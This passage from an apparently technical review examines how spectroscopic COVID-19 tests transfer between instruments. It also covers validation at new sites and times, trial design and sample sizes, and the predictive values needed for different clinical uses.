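The best clinical evidence on transfer between instruments comes from cancer research. *System transferability of Raman-based oesophageal tissue classification using modern machine learning* (Blake, Gaifulina and colleagues, 2024) studied 61 tissue samples from 51 patients. The researchers cut neighbouring slices from each sample and sent one to each of three English centres, which used the same spectrometer model and protocol. The instruments' wavenumber axes agreed to within 0.5 cm⁻¹. In the worked example, a shift of that size would change the reading by 12% instead of 43%.

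The team trained models to sort the tissue into five types, from normal to cancerous. The table shows their accuracies, averaged over the three possible training centres. "Corrected" means the team also adjusted for each instrument's intensity response and for the signal from its lens.

| Model | New patients, same centre | Other two centres, uncorrected | Other two centres, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
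| Principal components with linear discriminant analysis | 63% | 66% | 69% |
| Support vector machine | 67% | 68% | 66% |
| Neural network | 65% | 66% | 65% |

Accuracy didn't fall at the other centres, and correction made little difference. Blake and colleagues conclude that models transfer well between instruments of the same design when everyone follows the same protocol.

However, the comparison isn't quite fair. In the first column, the models classified patients who were not in the training data, but in the other two, the test slices came from the same patients as the training slices. As with repeat spectra from one person, this could have raised the accuracy and hidden a loss caused by the change of instrument. The neural network trained at the first centre classified all of its training samples correctly but only 67% and 61% of the neighbouring slices at the other two centres. Differences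 between slices and between instruments may each explain part of that drop. Testing the models on patients and centres that were both left out of training would have separated the two effects.

A simulation in the same study avoids this problem. The team used different patients for training and testing, and shifted only the test spectra, by up to about 10 cm⁻¹ in either direction. The support vector machine lost accuracy fastest, and the neural network was the most robust. All the models tolerated shifts as large as the real differences between the three instruments. This supports the team's conclusion for well-matched instruments, although identifying cancerous tissue may rely on larger spectral differences than detecting COVID-19 in saliva. Alcolea-Rodriguez and colleagues regard the three-centre result as only a partial solution because hospitals use many different spectrometers.

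Among the main COVID-19 studies, Yin's serum study, the Milan saliva study, Wood's infrared study and the Finnish swab study don't report results for a finished model on a second instrument. The Montreal group changed instruments when it moved from dried to liquid saliva, but it trained new models for the new device. The published accuracies therefore don't show how any of these models would perform on another unit, even one of the same design.

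### Adapting spectra or models to a new instrument

If differences remain after calibration, developers can adjust the new instrument's spectra to resemble those from the original one. This is known as calibration transfer. In direct standardisation, staff measure the same set of samples on both instruments and look for a matrix F that converts one set of spectra into the other:

X₁ ≈ X₂F, which gives F = X₂⁺X₁.

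Each row of X₁ is the spectrum of one sample on the original instrument, and the same row of X₂ is its spectrum on the new one. Using X₂⁺, the pseudoinverse of X₂, gives the F with the smallest squared error. The software multiplies each new patient's spectrum by F before passing it to the locked model.

With 700 intensities per spectrum, the matrix F has 490,000 entries. Thirty samples supply only 30 × 700 = 21,000 readings, so infinitely many matrices fit them exactly, and most would convert the next patient's spectrum poorly. Piecewise direct standardisation solves this by using only nearby wavenumbers. To estimate what the original instrument would have recorded at 1003 cm⁻¹, it might combine the new instrument's readings at that point and at the two points on each side. That leaves five coefficients to estimate from 30 samples at each wavenumber, or about 3,500 coefficients in all. If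 the new instrument shifts every band by one point, the fitted coefficients select the reading at the neighbouring point.

Both versions can be used without knowing who is infected, but they require samples that stay the same as they move between instruments. Saliva changes within hours and dries unevenly, so staff would have to freeze many portions of each sample and treat them identically. Plastics and powders are more stable, but the paracetamol results show that a correction learned from one material may not work for another.

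Another approach is to train the model on spectra from many instruments, so that its predictions don't depend on which one was used. A new instrument then needs only ordinary calibration. Every training instrument must measure both infected and uninfected people, because otherwise the model could learn to distinguish the instruments instead of detecting infection. Blake and colleagues cite earlier work in which this approach failed with traditional models such as partial least squares. In their own study, training on all three centres together gave accuracies of 64% to 68%, about the same as training on one. This isn't surprising, since the extra spectra came from the same 51 patients.

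Developers can also imitate instrument differences by shifting or distorting the training spectra, but Qin's experiments with distorted bacterial spectra show that this can reduce accuracy. When the distortion was a curved background, retraining the classifier on similarly distorted spectra, with ten training spectra per strain, recovered an average of 25 percentage points of accuracy. When the distortion was random noise, retraining lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points.

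Domain adaptation uses unlabelled patient spectra from the new instrument. A neural network learns to classify the original, labelled spectra while also making its internal representation of the two instruments' spectra as similar as possible. In one common form, training minimises

classification error + λ × (difference between the two instruments' representations),

where λ sets how much the second term counts. The danger is that the two groups of patients may really differ. If 45% of the people in the training data had COVID-19 but only 7% of those at the new clinic do, forcing the two sets of spectra to look alike could make uninfected people resemble infected ones.

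Low-rank fine-tuning changes the network itself, using spectra from patients whose PCR results are known. Developers leave each of the network's large weight matrices W unchanged and add a small correction:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 700 rows and 100 columns, it contains 70,000 weights. If B is 700 × 4 and A is 4 × 100, the correction has only 3,200 adjustable numbers. This lowers the risk of overfitting but doesn't remove it, since a few dozen patients are still a small sample.

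| Method | What the new instrument must measure | PCR results needed from its patients? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | Lamp, reference materials and certified glass | No |
| Direct or piecewise direct standardisation | The same samples as the original instrument | No |
| Training on many instruments | Reference materials only | No |
| Domain adaptation | Spectra from a varied group of patients | No |
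| Low-rank fine-tuning | Spectra from infected and uninfected patients | Yes |

Some of these ideas have worked on simple chemical samples. Sloan-Dennison and colleagues report that Park and colleagues used a neural network called MVNet to reduce the variation between laboratories in the European adenine data. Patients' samples are a harder test, because the software has to remove instrument differences without removing the weak signs of disease.

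Building near-identical instruments, calibrating each one and leaving the model unchanged is the simplest approach for a COVID-19 test, and probably the best. Standardisation would be the next choice. Fine-tuning at every clinic would work poorly for a product, because each clinic would then have its own model, and the accuracy of each would have to be tested separately.

### What the standards cover

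ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes four documents on Raman instruments that Fales and colleagues reviewed.

| Document | What it covers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| E1683 | Overview of calibration, resolution, stray light and sensitivity | Dates from 1995 and partly describes obsolete detectors |
| E1840 | Band positions for eight reference materials | Gives no method for calculating the calibration |
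| E2529 | Measuring resolution with a lamp or calcite | Calcite tests resolution at only one point on the axis |
| E2911 | Correcting intensity with certified glass | The result depends on how staff position the glass |

The European project CHARISMA has tried to combine these steps in one protocol. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Raman Spectroscopy through Open Science and FAIR Principles* (Coca-Lopez, Alcolea-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the protocol covers wavenumber, intensity and resolution, as well as "twinning", which matches one instrument's intensities to another's. Laboratories have tested the protocol through VAMAS, an international programme that runs comparisons in preparation for formal standards.

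All of this work concerns the spectrometer, but a medical test also includes a sample holder or probe, preprocessing software and a classifier. In 2021 the FDA researchers knew of no standard method for evaluating the hardware and software together. Cutfield, Ember and colleagues (2026) observe in *Shining a light on brain tumors* that the ASTM standards were written for general chemical analysis and don't fully suit measurements inside the body. A general standard also can't specify how much wavenumber error is acceptable for a particular COVID-19 model, so an instrument could meet every ASTM recommendation and still give some patients the wrong result.

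### Measuring the same patients on several units

A maker can answer that question by measuring the same patient samples on several units of the finished product. The samples should come from people whose data were not used to train the model, and many should have scores near the decision threshold, as in the stability experiments.

One practical design uses 40 saliva samples, half of them infected, and ten units from different production batches. Staff divide each sample into identical portions and freeze them. Every unit measures all 40 samples, in random order, on each of three days. Each unit has a different operator each day, and all the operators work every day, so the analysis can separate the operators' effects from those of the day. Staff also measure some portions twice in a row. The design needs 1,200 measurements plus these repeats. The Montreal group needed 6 minutes to measure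 each sample of liquid saliva. At that rate, each unit would run for about four hours a day, excluding the repeats.

A variance components analysis then divides the variation in a patient's score by source. The figures below are invented and assume a test with scores from 0 to 1.

| Source | Standard deviation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.06 | 0.0036 | 42% |
| Operator | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 10% |
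| Day | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 19% |
| Repeat measurement | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 29% |
| Total | 0.093 | 0.0086 | 100% |

Suppose an infected person's average score across all units, operators and days is 0.60, and the threshold is 0.50. With a standard deviation of 0.093, the test misses this person about 14% of the time. Averaging three measurements in a row lowers this only to about 11%, because all three share the same unit, operator and day. Making all the units identical instead would lower it to 8%, so in this example the maker should work on the units first.

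The analysis should also check whether the difference between units varies from patient to patient. If one unit scores everyone 0.05 too high, subtracting 0.05 from its scores fixes the problem. But a unit might instead raise the scores of people with strongly fluorescent saliva and lower everyone else's, which can't be fixed by applying the same correction to every patient.

Testing three units instead of ten would give a very poor estimate of the variation between units. Even if the maker measured each unit's average score perfectly, the true standard deviation between units could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. With ten units, the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate.

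### Daily controls and refusing to report

An instrument that passes factory tests can still drift in the clinic. Fales and colleagues interpret the ASTM advice to mean that users should record a dark spectrum, with no light reaching the detector, and measure a reference sample before each use. Staff also need to let the instrument settle. *Establishment of a clinical workflow for in vivo Raman spectroscopy* (2025) reports that, in an operating theatre, the detector took up to 10 minutes to cool to −65 °C and room lighting could produce false features in the spectrum.

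A saliva test needs two kinds of daily control. A stable solid such as polystyrene shows whether the bands are in the right place and have the right relative heights. Frozen portions of two saliva pools, one clearly negative and one weakly positive, test the whole process from sample to score. The positive pool should score only slightly above the threshold, because a strongly positive sample would still pass after considerable drift. When a pool runs low, staff should measure the old and new pools side by side for several days.

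Laboratories often set a control's limits at three standard deviations from its usual value, which gives a false alarm about once in 370 measurements. Those limits may be too wide here. In the invented example, one unit's scores vary between days, operators and repeats with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a positive control that normally scores 0.60 could fall to 0.39, well below the threshold, without triggering an alarm. The maker should instead decide how much drift is acceptable by shifting and distorting stored patient spectra until too many results change. If normal variation exceeds that limit, the instrument needs improvement before it goes on sale.

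The software should enforce the limits automatically. If a control fails, it should withhold patient results until staff have recalibrated the instrument and the control passes. It should also flag every result since the last successful control, because the drift may have begun at any time since then and those patients may need a PCR test. Researchers quoted in *Spectroscopy* warn that replacing or substantially repairing an instrument may require transferring the model again. In addition to the routine control, a unit with a new laser or detector should therefore measure stored patient samples and reproduce their earlier scores before it returns to use.

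## External validation at new sites and in later periods

An instrument can pass its daily controls while the model running on it gives wrong answers because the patients have changed. Researchers check for such failures with external validation, which means testing a finished model on people from other places or times whose data were not used to build it. But papers use the term for several kinds of test, some of which reveal much less than others.

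### What each kind of test can reveal

| Test data | What differs from the training data | Problems the test can expose | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People held out from the same study | Only the individuals | Overfitting, and leakage in earlier cross-validation | Confounders that affect the whole study |
| Later patients at the same site | Season, variants, immunity, age of the instrument | Drift, and reliance on differences between months | Peculiarities of the site, such as its tubes or its choice of controls |
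| Patients at a new site | Staff, population and usually the instrument | Reliance on one site's handling or hardware | Changes over time, and problems that developers fix on the spot |
| Later patients at new sites, tested by an outside team with a locked product | All of the above | Most failures that would occur in ordinary use | The cause of a failure, unless staff recorded enough to trace it |

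The differences in the second column are examples of dataset shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used on. Some shifts make a test much less useful without changing its AUC. In the invented example from the first section, a threshold of 0.5 gave a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Suppose every score at a new clinic is 0.2 higher. A threshold of 0.5 now has the same effect as a threshold of 0.3 did before, so sensitivity rises to 97% and specificity falls to 70%, while the AUC stays at 0.95. Developers who choose a new threshold for the new data would miss this. External validation therefore has to use the locked threshold as well as the locked model.

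### "External" samples from the same laboratory

Berus, Nowicka and colleagues (2023), in *SERS Signature of SARS-CoV-2 in Saliva and Nasopharyngeal Swabs*, used the term "external validation" loosely, for a test of their completed models on 20 further saliva samples and 16 further swabs. They measured samples from a medical university in Łódź, Poland, on silver-coated silicon, with 15 spectra per sample. The table gives the results for their preferred model, a support vector machine.

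| | Accuracy on training samples | Accuracy on "external" samples | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliva | 100% of 149 | 90% (18 of 20) | 68% to 99% |
| Swabs | 100% of 104 | 75% (12 of 16) | 48% to 93% |

The team learned the PCR results of the extra samples only after measuring them, which is good practice. The extra samples showed that the perfect scores overstated accuracy. Cross-validation had also given 100%, probably because the team split the data by spectrum instead of by person.

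Berus and colleagues do not report that their 20 saliva samples came from a new hospital, period or instrument. They also compared three types of model on these samples before recommending the best, which correctly classified two more people than the others.

The label "external validation" is defensible under a broad definition. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging studies of prediction models, defines it as testing on participants whose data the developers didn't use. But readers will probably expect evidence that the model works in another city or another winter, and this study has none.

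The samples also can't be used again as a fresh test. Szymborski, Berus and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for COVID-19 Determination Using Surface-Enhanced Raman Spectroscopy*, reanalysed the spectra with five-fold cross-validation and apparently pooled the "external" samples with the rest. Both papers have 289 samples in total, although the earlier one counts 169 as saliva and the later one 175.

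### A finger scan tested on later patients

A study from New Jersey shows what researchers can learn by testing a device on later patients. In *Point-of-Care No-Specimen Diagnostic Platform Using Machine Learning and Raman Spectroscopy*, Chefitz, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe a device they built that needs no sample. The patient inserts an index finger, and an 830-nanometre laser shines on it for three 20-second periods. The team hoped to detect changes in the blood beneath the skin caused by the virus or the body's response to it.

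Between June 2021 and August 2022, staff at one hospital scanned 476 people who were having a nasal PCR test. After quality control, 455 people remained (382 outpatients and 73 inpatients), of whom 148 were infected and 307 uninfected. Quality control excluded 12 of the 160 infected people (7.5%) but only 9 of the 316 uninfected people (2.8%), and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The model used gradient boosting, adding up the predictions of 500 small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The team first tested it with five-fold cross-validation, mixing patients from all months. They then trained it on the 404 patients scanned before 1 July 2022 and tested it on the 51 scanned later, 22 of whom were infected. The paper's abstract and main text give slightly different results for the later patients.

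| | Random five-fold split | Later patients, main text | Later patients, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.896 | 0.684 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 81.8% (18 of 22) | 86.3% (19 of 22) |
| Specificity | 83.7% | 51.7% (15 of 29) | 51.7% (15 of 29) |

The two sensitivities differ by one patient. The 95% confidence interval is 60% to 95% for 18 of 22 patients and 65% to 97% for 19 of 22.

Even these wide intervals may be too favourable, because they are valid only if the team fixed the threshold in advance. Chefitz and colleagues say they focused on thresholds that gave a sensitivity of at least 80%. With 22 infected people, 18 correct detections is the minimum that meets this target, so they may have chosen the threshold after seeing the later results. In that case the sensitivity carries little information and the specificity is more useful, but nearly half of the uninfected people tested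 positive.

### Why accuracy fell

Chefitz and colleagues suggest that mutations in the virus changed the spectra. Several other explanations are at least as plausible.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop in AUC. The standard error is about 0.08 for the later patients and 0.025 for the random split, so the drop of 0.21 is about 2.6 times the combined standard error. But the size of the drop is very uncertain, because the true AUC for later patients could lie between about 0.53 and 0.83. A shortage of training data can't explain the drop, because the model had 404 training patients in the split by date and only about 364 in each round of cross-validation.

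Mutations probably have little direct effect on the scan, because even saliva usually contains too little virus for an ordinary Raman measurement, and the scan has to work through skin. The training data also covered the biggest viral change of the period, from Delta to Omicron around December 2021. Variants might still alter the body's response. *Portable Breath-Based Volatile Organic Compound Monitoring for the Detection of COVID-19* (2023) cites a study in which breath profiles differed between the Delta and Omicron waves. But patients in different waves also differed in their immunity and treatment, so the virus may not have caused the difference.

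Vaccination and earlier infections could have weakened the response that the model had learned to detect. The share of infected people also rose from 31% before July to 43% afterwards, which wouldn't itself change the AUC but suggests that the hospital was testing a somewhat different group of people. The later infections may have been milder, or more of the uninfected people may have had other respiratory illnesses. The team collected symptoms, Ct values and vaccination data for some patients but doesn't compare them between the two periods.

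The device may also have drifted. The same unit ran for 14 months, and the paper doesn't describe regular calibration or control measurements. Drift can do more than spoil later results, because it can also inflate the accuracy of a random split. Suppose a clinic tests 200 people during a winter wave, half of them infected, and 200 in quieter months, a tenth of them infected. Of the 120 infected people, 83% came in winter, compared with 36% of the 280 uninfected people. A model that recognised only the winter spectra, for example from a slightly misaligned laser, would have an AUC of

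½ × (1 + 0.83 − 0.36) ≈ 0.74

without detecting infection at all. A random split preserves this shortcut because it puts people from every month in the training data. A split by date largely removes it. The finger scan may therefore never have been as accurate as 0.896 suggests.

The wavenumbers the model relied on make this more plausible. Chefitz and colleagues report that the most important ones lay between 1700 and 2200 cm⁻¹, and elsewhere mention 1800, 2200 and 2400 cm⁻¹. Most of this range belongs to the "silent region" between the fingerprint bands and the carbon–hydrogen bands, where tissue produces almost no Raman signal. Oancea and colleagues note that researchers often delete this region because it is irrelevant and its noise can skew the analysis. The finger-scan team suggests proteins, lipids and the cyano groups of RNA as possible sources. But RNA has no cyano groups, and its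 carbon–nitrogen double bonds vibrate at lower wavenumbers. Leftover fluorescence or a signal from the instrument seems more likely. Infection might affect the fluorescence measured from skin, but so could skin colour, temperature or a dirty lens.

The team argues that a confounder is extremely unlikely because its 382 outpatients came from all four seasons. That makes it less likely that one unrelated illness explains the result, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut based on time. Three further analyses of the existing data would help:

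- Train a model on uninfected people only, to predict whether staff scanned them before or after July. Success would point to drift or a change in the people tested, since none of them had the virus.
- Compare the scores of infected and uninfected people month by month. A fall among infected people alone would suggest a weaker response or a changed virus, whereas a shift in both groups would suggest the device.
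- Train on patients from before Omicron and test on the first Omicron patients. If mutations matter as much as the team suggests, accuracy should fall sharply there too.

Chefitz and colleagues propose retraining on recent patients, which could restore accuracy for a while whatever the cause of the decline. But if the device is drifting, the maker would have to keep retraining to compensate for a fault that it could repair. The regulator might also have to agree to each update of an authorised product.

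### The search for an independent test

As of late 2026, no spectroscopic COVID-19 test appears to have had a published trial in which an outside team applied a locked model and threshold to new patients at independent sites.

Breath tests need no swab, and several teams have tried them in hospitals or testing centres. Infected people may exhale different amounts of small molecules than uninfected people do, and these molecules absorb infrared light at characteristic wavelengths. *Breath analysis by ultra-sensitive broadband laser spectroscopy detects SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Liang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) measured them with a frequency comb, a laser that emits light at many evenly spaced and precisely known frequencies. Mirrors send the light through the breath repeatedly, so even molecules at concentrations of parts per trillion absorb enough to measure.

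The team collected breath from 170 people, 83 of them infected, at the University of Colorado Boulder between May 2021 and January 2022. A PLS-DA model using 14,836 absorption readings reached an AUC of 0.849. To calculate the AUC, the team randomly assigned 140 people to training and 30 to testing, and repeated this 10,000 times. The stated uncertainty of 0.004 reflects different analysis settings, while the standard error with only 170 people is about 0.03.

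Liang and colleagues found that their method couldn't distinguish people born in odd months from those born in even months (AUC 0.516), which suggests that the analysis didn't create false accuracy. It predicted smoking, sex and two digestive complaints with AUCs of only 0.6 to 0.7, so none of these is likely to explain the main result by itself. But the study covered several waves of infection, and a random split can't rule out that the model relied on differences related to the date. Infected volunteers also gave breath samples about two days after their PCR test, by which time some may have cleared the virus. In *Quantum Sensing for Early Disease Detection in Children with Pneumonia and Asthma*, Ambroggio and Ye propose using the technique for those diseases, which wouldn't validate the COVID-19 model.

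A portable infrared spectrometer gave a similar result in Coventry, England. Laird, Debenham and colleagues (2023), in *Breath Analysis of COVID-19 Patients in a Tertiary UK Hospital*, tested 59 infected and 26 uninfected patients and reported an AUC of 0.87 from ten-fold cross-validation. They selected the most useful wavenumbers within each training set, which avoids a common form of data leakage. However, all the patients came from one hospital, and the controls were people arriving for surgery. The most informative molecules included ethanol, which hand gel also gives off, and carbon monoxide, which Laird and colleagues suspected came from outside air.

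Two larger studies report better figures. *Clinical trial and detection of SARS-CoV-2 by a commercial breath analysis test* evaluated a product that uses terahertz radiation, which lies between infrared light and microwaves. Among 70 infected and 500 uninfected people in southern Brazil, the product had a sensitivity of 92.6% and a specificity of 96.0%. The sensitivity calculation may have left out some infected people, because no whole number out of 70 gives 92.6%. In Singapore, Leong and colleagues tested a handheld SERS breathalyser on 501 people. According to the review *Miniaturized Raman Instruments for SERS-Based Point-of-Care Testing on Respiratory Viruses*, sensitivity and specificity both exceeded 95%, but the study used a case-control design, which tends to inflate both. Either device would be a good candidate for an independent trial elsewhere.

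Breath tests that don't use light show that larger trials are feasible, but also that adding a second hospital doesn't guarantee a reliable model. Liang and colleagues cite a trial with 2,409 people that used gas chromatography and mass spectrometry, which separate molecules and then identify them by mass. The test had a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 99.3%. Ion mobility spectrometry instead sorts charged molecules by how fast they drift through a gas. Hallam (2020), in *Take My Breath Assay*, describes a study of this method in Edinburgh and Dortmund, where accuracy across the two sites was over 80%. *Rapid point-of-care detection of SARS-CoV-2 infection in exhaled breath* used a similar method on 380 emergency patients with respiratory symptoms at two German centres. A decision tree reached a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 86%, but the researchers warned that the result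 was not robust to changes in the dataset. A simpler linear model had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 52%.

### Designing the decisive study

A convincing trial would test the finished product in the hands of its intended users. Its main rules would be these:

- The maker locks the preprocessing, model, threshold and rejection rule, and registers the analysis plan before the first patient enrols.
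- Several clinics that had no part in development take part. Each uses at least two production units, so that the analysis can separate differences between units from differences between clinics.
- Ordinary clinic staff run the test and invite consecutive patients who fit the intended use. Enrolment lasts long enough to include influenza and RSV seasons.
- Each patient gives the spectroscopic sample or scan and the PCR swab within minutes, before anyone knows either result. The software stores its answer with a time stamp, and the PCR laboratory never sees it.
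- All sites use the same PCR assay and the same definition of a positive result.

The last rule matters because laboratories use different cutoffs for a positive PCR. The laboratory that supplied Berus and colleagues called a sample positive only if both viral genes were detected by cycle 38. In the finger-scan study, the device missed some patients whose PCR turned positive only at cycle 40, a sign of very little viral RNA.

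The protocol must also specify how to handle disagreements between PCR and the new test. If researchers repeat the PCR only for those patients and accept every correction, the new test's accuracy can rise but never fall, because nobody rechecks the results that agreed. The main analysis should therefore keep the original PCR result. Researchers can also repeat the PCR for everyone, or for the disagreements plus a random sample of the agreements, and report the analysis of those repeat results separately.

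Studies also need a rule for handling invalid results. *Rapid point-of-care detection of SARS-CoV-2 infection in exhaled breath*, the German breath study, reports that specificity for air from the lungs was 85.5% among the 361 patients whose tests followed the protocol and 80.9% among all 380. Sensitivity was slightly higher among all patients, at 84.4% compared with 82.9%. A strict rule is to allow one repeat test and, if the result is still invalid, count it as a false negative for an infected patient and a false positive for an uninfected one. Researchers can also report accuracy among valid results alone.

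Researchers should report the results for each clinic, because the overall sensitivity can hide a serious failure at one site. If the test finds 27 of 28 infected people at each of four clinics but only 17 of 28 at the fifth, its overall sensitivity is still 89%.

### How many people to enrol

To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a study needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

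infected people. For an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025 ≈ 139. If 10% of the people tested are infected, the study needs about 1,390 participants. At the Montreal clinic's lower infection rate, it would need nearly 2,100.

The simple formula assumes that every test gives a valid result and that accuracy is the same at all clinics. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time. The last two rows assume that differences between clinics account for 2% of the variation in whether the test detects an infected person.

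| Situation | Infected people needed | Participants at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 139 | 1,390 |
| One test in ten gives no valid result | 155 | 1,550 |
| Accuracy varies, ten clinics | 189 | 1,890 |
| Accuracy varies, five clinics | 307 | 3,070 |

Patients at the same clinic share its staff, instruments and local population, so each extra patient there adds less information than a patient at a new clinic. This makes ten small sites better than five large ones, though they cost more to set up. Because the number of infected people varies by chance, a study that enrolled exactly 1,390 participants would include fewer than 139 infected people about half the time. It is safer to keep enrolling until enough PCR tests are positive. Specificity is less of a problem, because 1,251 uninfected people would be enough to estimate a specificity of 95% to within about 1 percentage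 point.

Measuring accuracy in subgroups can further increase the number of participants needed. Skin colour is especially important for a finger scan, because melanin, the main skin pigment, absorbs light and can add to the background. Chefitz and colleagues recorded skin colour for some patients because pulse oximeters, which also shine light through a finger, can give misleading readings on darker skin, but they left the analysis for future work. If people with the darkest skin make up 10% of a trial with 139 infected people, only about 14 of the infected people will be in that group, and the margin of error for the group's sensitivity will be about 16 points. Reducing it to 10 points would take 35 infected people in the group. The organisers should choose clinics that can recruit enough people with the darkest skin, and measure skin colour with an instrument, since people may describe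 the same shade differently. For a saliva test, subgroups based on age, symptoms, vaccination and time since infection are more important.

### Reporting guidelines and risk of bias

Three recent guidelines help readers judge such a study, and two of them concern reporting. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers any study that develops a prediction model or evaluates its performance, whether the model uses regression or machine learning. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers studies of how accurately an AI-based test identifies a condition. A paper that builds a spectral model and measures its accuracy could follow both.

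Sounderajah and colleagues added or changed 18 of the 40 items in STARD-AI to suit AI. Several items address problems in the COVID-19 studies. Researchers should state whether they fixed the threshold in advance, how they handled invalid results, how much time passed between the new test and the reference test, and who will use the product. If they used an external dataset, they should explain how it differs from the training data. If Berus's team had followed that item, readers could have seen at once that the extra samples differed little from the training data.

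A study can report its methods fully even if they are poor. Assessors can use PROBAST+AI to judge whether the methods are sound. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, grouped under participants, predictors (here the spectra), outcome and analysis. Assessors also judge whether the study fits the use they have in mind. The table applies the main evaluation questions to the finger scan's test on later patients. Other assessors might judge some of the answers differently.

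| Question, in shortened form | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Was the study design appropriate? | Probably yes | Staff enrolled people who were having a PCR test anyway |
| Were the participants representative? | Unclear | One hospital, no mention of consecutive enrolment, and more exclusions among infected people |
| Did staff measure everyone's spectra in a similar way? | Unclear | One device and protocol, but no record of drift |
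| Did they do so without knowing the PCR result? | Probably yes | The scan and the swab took place together, though some inpatients may already have had a diagnosis |
| Was the outcome well defined, and the timing right? | Yes | The hospital laboratory ran PCR on a swab taken at the time of the scan |
| Was the sample large enough? | No | Only 22 infected people |
| Did the analysis handle missing data properly? | Unclear | The paper doesn't explain why 21 people dropped out |
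| Did the researchers avoid data leakage? | Probably not | They scaled the data correctly, but apparently tuned the model on all 455 patients, including the 51 later ones |
| Did they measure performance properly? | No | No confidence intervals, and no check of whether predicted probabilities matched actual infection rates |

The outcome is sound, but the analysis has a high risk of bias. Moons and colleagues point out that bias can make a model look worse as well as better, so assessors should consider its likely direction. Tuning the model with the later patients' data or choosing the threshold from their results would tend to raise its accuracy on those patients, so neither can explain why accuracy fell. A stricter analysis might well have found a larger drop.

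## How accurate the test must be for each clinical use

A good trial measures how often a test is right about infected people and about uninfected people. But patients and doctors need to know how likely a person with a given result is to be infected. That also depends on how common the infection is among the people tested, so the same test can be useful in one clinic and nearly useless in another.

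### Predictive values

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are right, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative results that are right. With prevalence p, the share of tested people who are infected,

PPV = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

NPV = specificity × (1 − p) / (specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p).

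Suppose a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 people, 5% of whom are infected. It finds 45 of the 50 infected people but also gives 95 of the 950 uninfected people a positive result. Only 45 of the 140 positive results are right, a PPV of 32%. Of the 860 negative results, 855 are right, an NPV of 99.4%. At 30% prevalence, the same test gives 270 true and 70 false positives, so the PPV rises to 79%, while the NPV falls to 95.5%.

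The table repeats the calculation for the Montreal liquid-saliva test, using the accuracy that Ember and colleagues measured against two control groups, and for the antigen test that Fanshawe's team evaluated in English general practices.

| Test | Sensitivity, specificity | PPV at 5% | NPV at 5% | PPV at 30% | NPV at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raman, uninfected clinic visitors as controls | 68%, 73% | 12% | 97.7% | 52% | 84% |
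| Raman, healthy staff as controls | 95%, 83% | 23% | 99.7% | 71% | 97% |
| Antigen test | 70.4%, 99.3% | 84% | 98.5% | 98% | 89% |

The first row applies to a testing clinic, because its visitors are not all as healthy as hospital staff. An NPV of 97.7% is only 2.7 percentage points above the 95% that a device would reach at 5% prevalence by labelling everyone negative.

### Four uses and their errors

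| Use | After a positive result | After a negative result | Error that usually does more harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening people without symptoms | Isolation and a PCR test | Normal life until the next round | False positive, unless the person is about to meet vulnerable people |
| Triage before PCR | A PCR test | No PCR test | Missed infection, because nobody checks it |
| Replacing an antigen test | Isolation, and treatment for people at high risk | A repeat test after 48 hours | False positive, because antigen tests cause so few |
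| Supporting a clinician's diagnosis | Treatment, or PCR if the result is surprising | A search for other causes, or PCR if suspicion remains | Missed infection in a high-risk patient, who may lose the chance of early treatment |

For screening, the closest official benchmark is *Target Product Profile* (2021), the UK regulator's specification for COVID-19 breath tests in places such as schools and workplaces. It covers tests that detect changes in metabolism as well as those that detect the virus. At minimum, it requires sensitivity above 70% and specificity above 99%. Among 10,000 people with 1% prevalence, a test that just met these limits would detect 70 infections, miss 30 and give up to 99 false positives. Testing everyone twice a week for six months would produce 5,148 false positives. At the Montreal test's specificity of 73%, a single round would produce about 2,670.

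Scholtz's team argued that screening may justify a low threshold, but these numbers support a high one when infection is rare and people test often. Sensitivity matters more when screening care home visitors, because one missed infection can start an outbreak. Ember and colleagues suggest that a test with 95% sensitivity would suit such decisions. However, their 95% figure comes from infected people who mostly had symptoms, and infections may be harder to detect in visitors who feel well.

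A triage test is meant to reduce the number of PCR tests. If 1,000 people came to the Montreal clinic, about 67 would be infected. After the saliva test, 298 people would go on to PCR and 702 would not, including 21 of the infected. Lowering the threshold would catch more infections but also send more people to PCR. With an AUC of 0.72, and assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread in infected and uninfected people, a threshold that caught 95% of infections would also send about 80% of uninfected people to PCR.

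The saliva test would be a poor replacement for antigen tests. Among 1,000 people at 5% prevalence, it would find 34 infections and give about 257 false positives, while the antigen test would find 35 and give about 7. Ember and colleagues say their test's sensitivity of 68% is higher than the median for antigen tests, which they give as 62%. But 62% is the midpoint of the range they cite, 25.6% to 99.1%, so it may not be a median. The pooled sensitivity from 45 studies of self-testing was 77%.

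### The World Health Organization's target

A target product profile (TPP) lists the minimum and preferred features of a product that a health agency wants developers to make. WHO's *TPP* for point-of-care COVID-19 tests applies to people with suspected infection and their close contacts where PCR is unavailable or too slow.

| | Minimum | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | at least 80% | at least 90% |
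| Specificity | at least 97% | above 97% |
| Time to result | up to 40 minutes | up to 20 minutes |
| Operator | Trained health worker or laboratory technician | Trained lay worker, or the patient |

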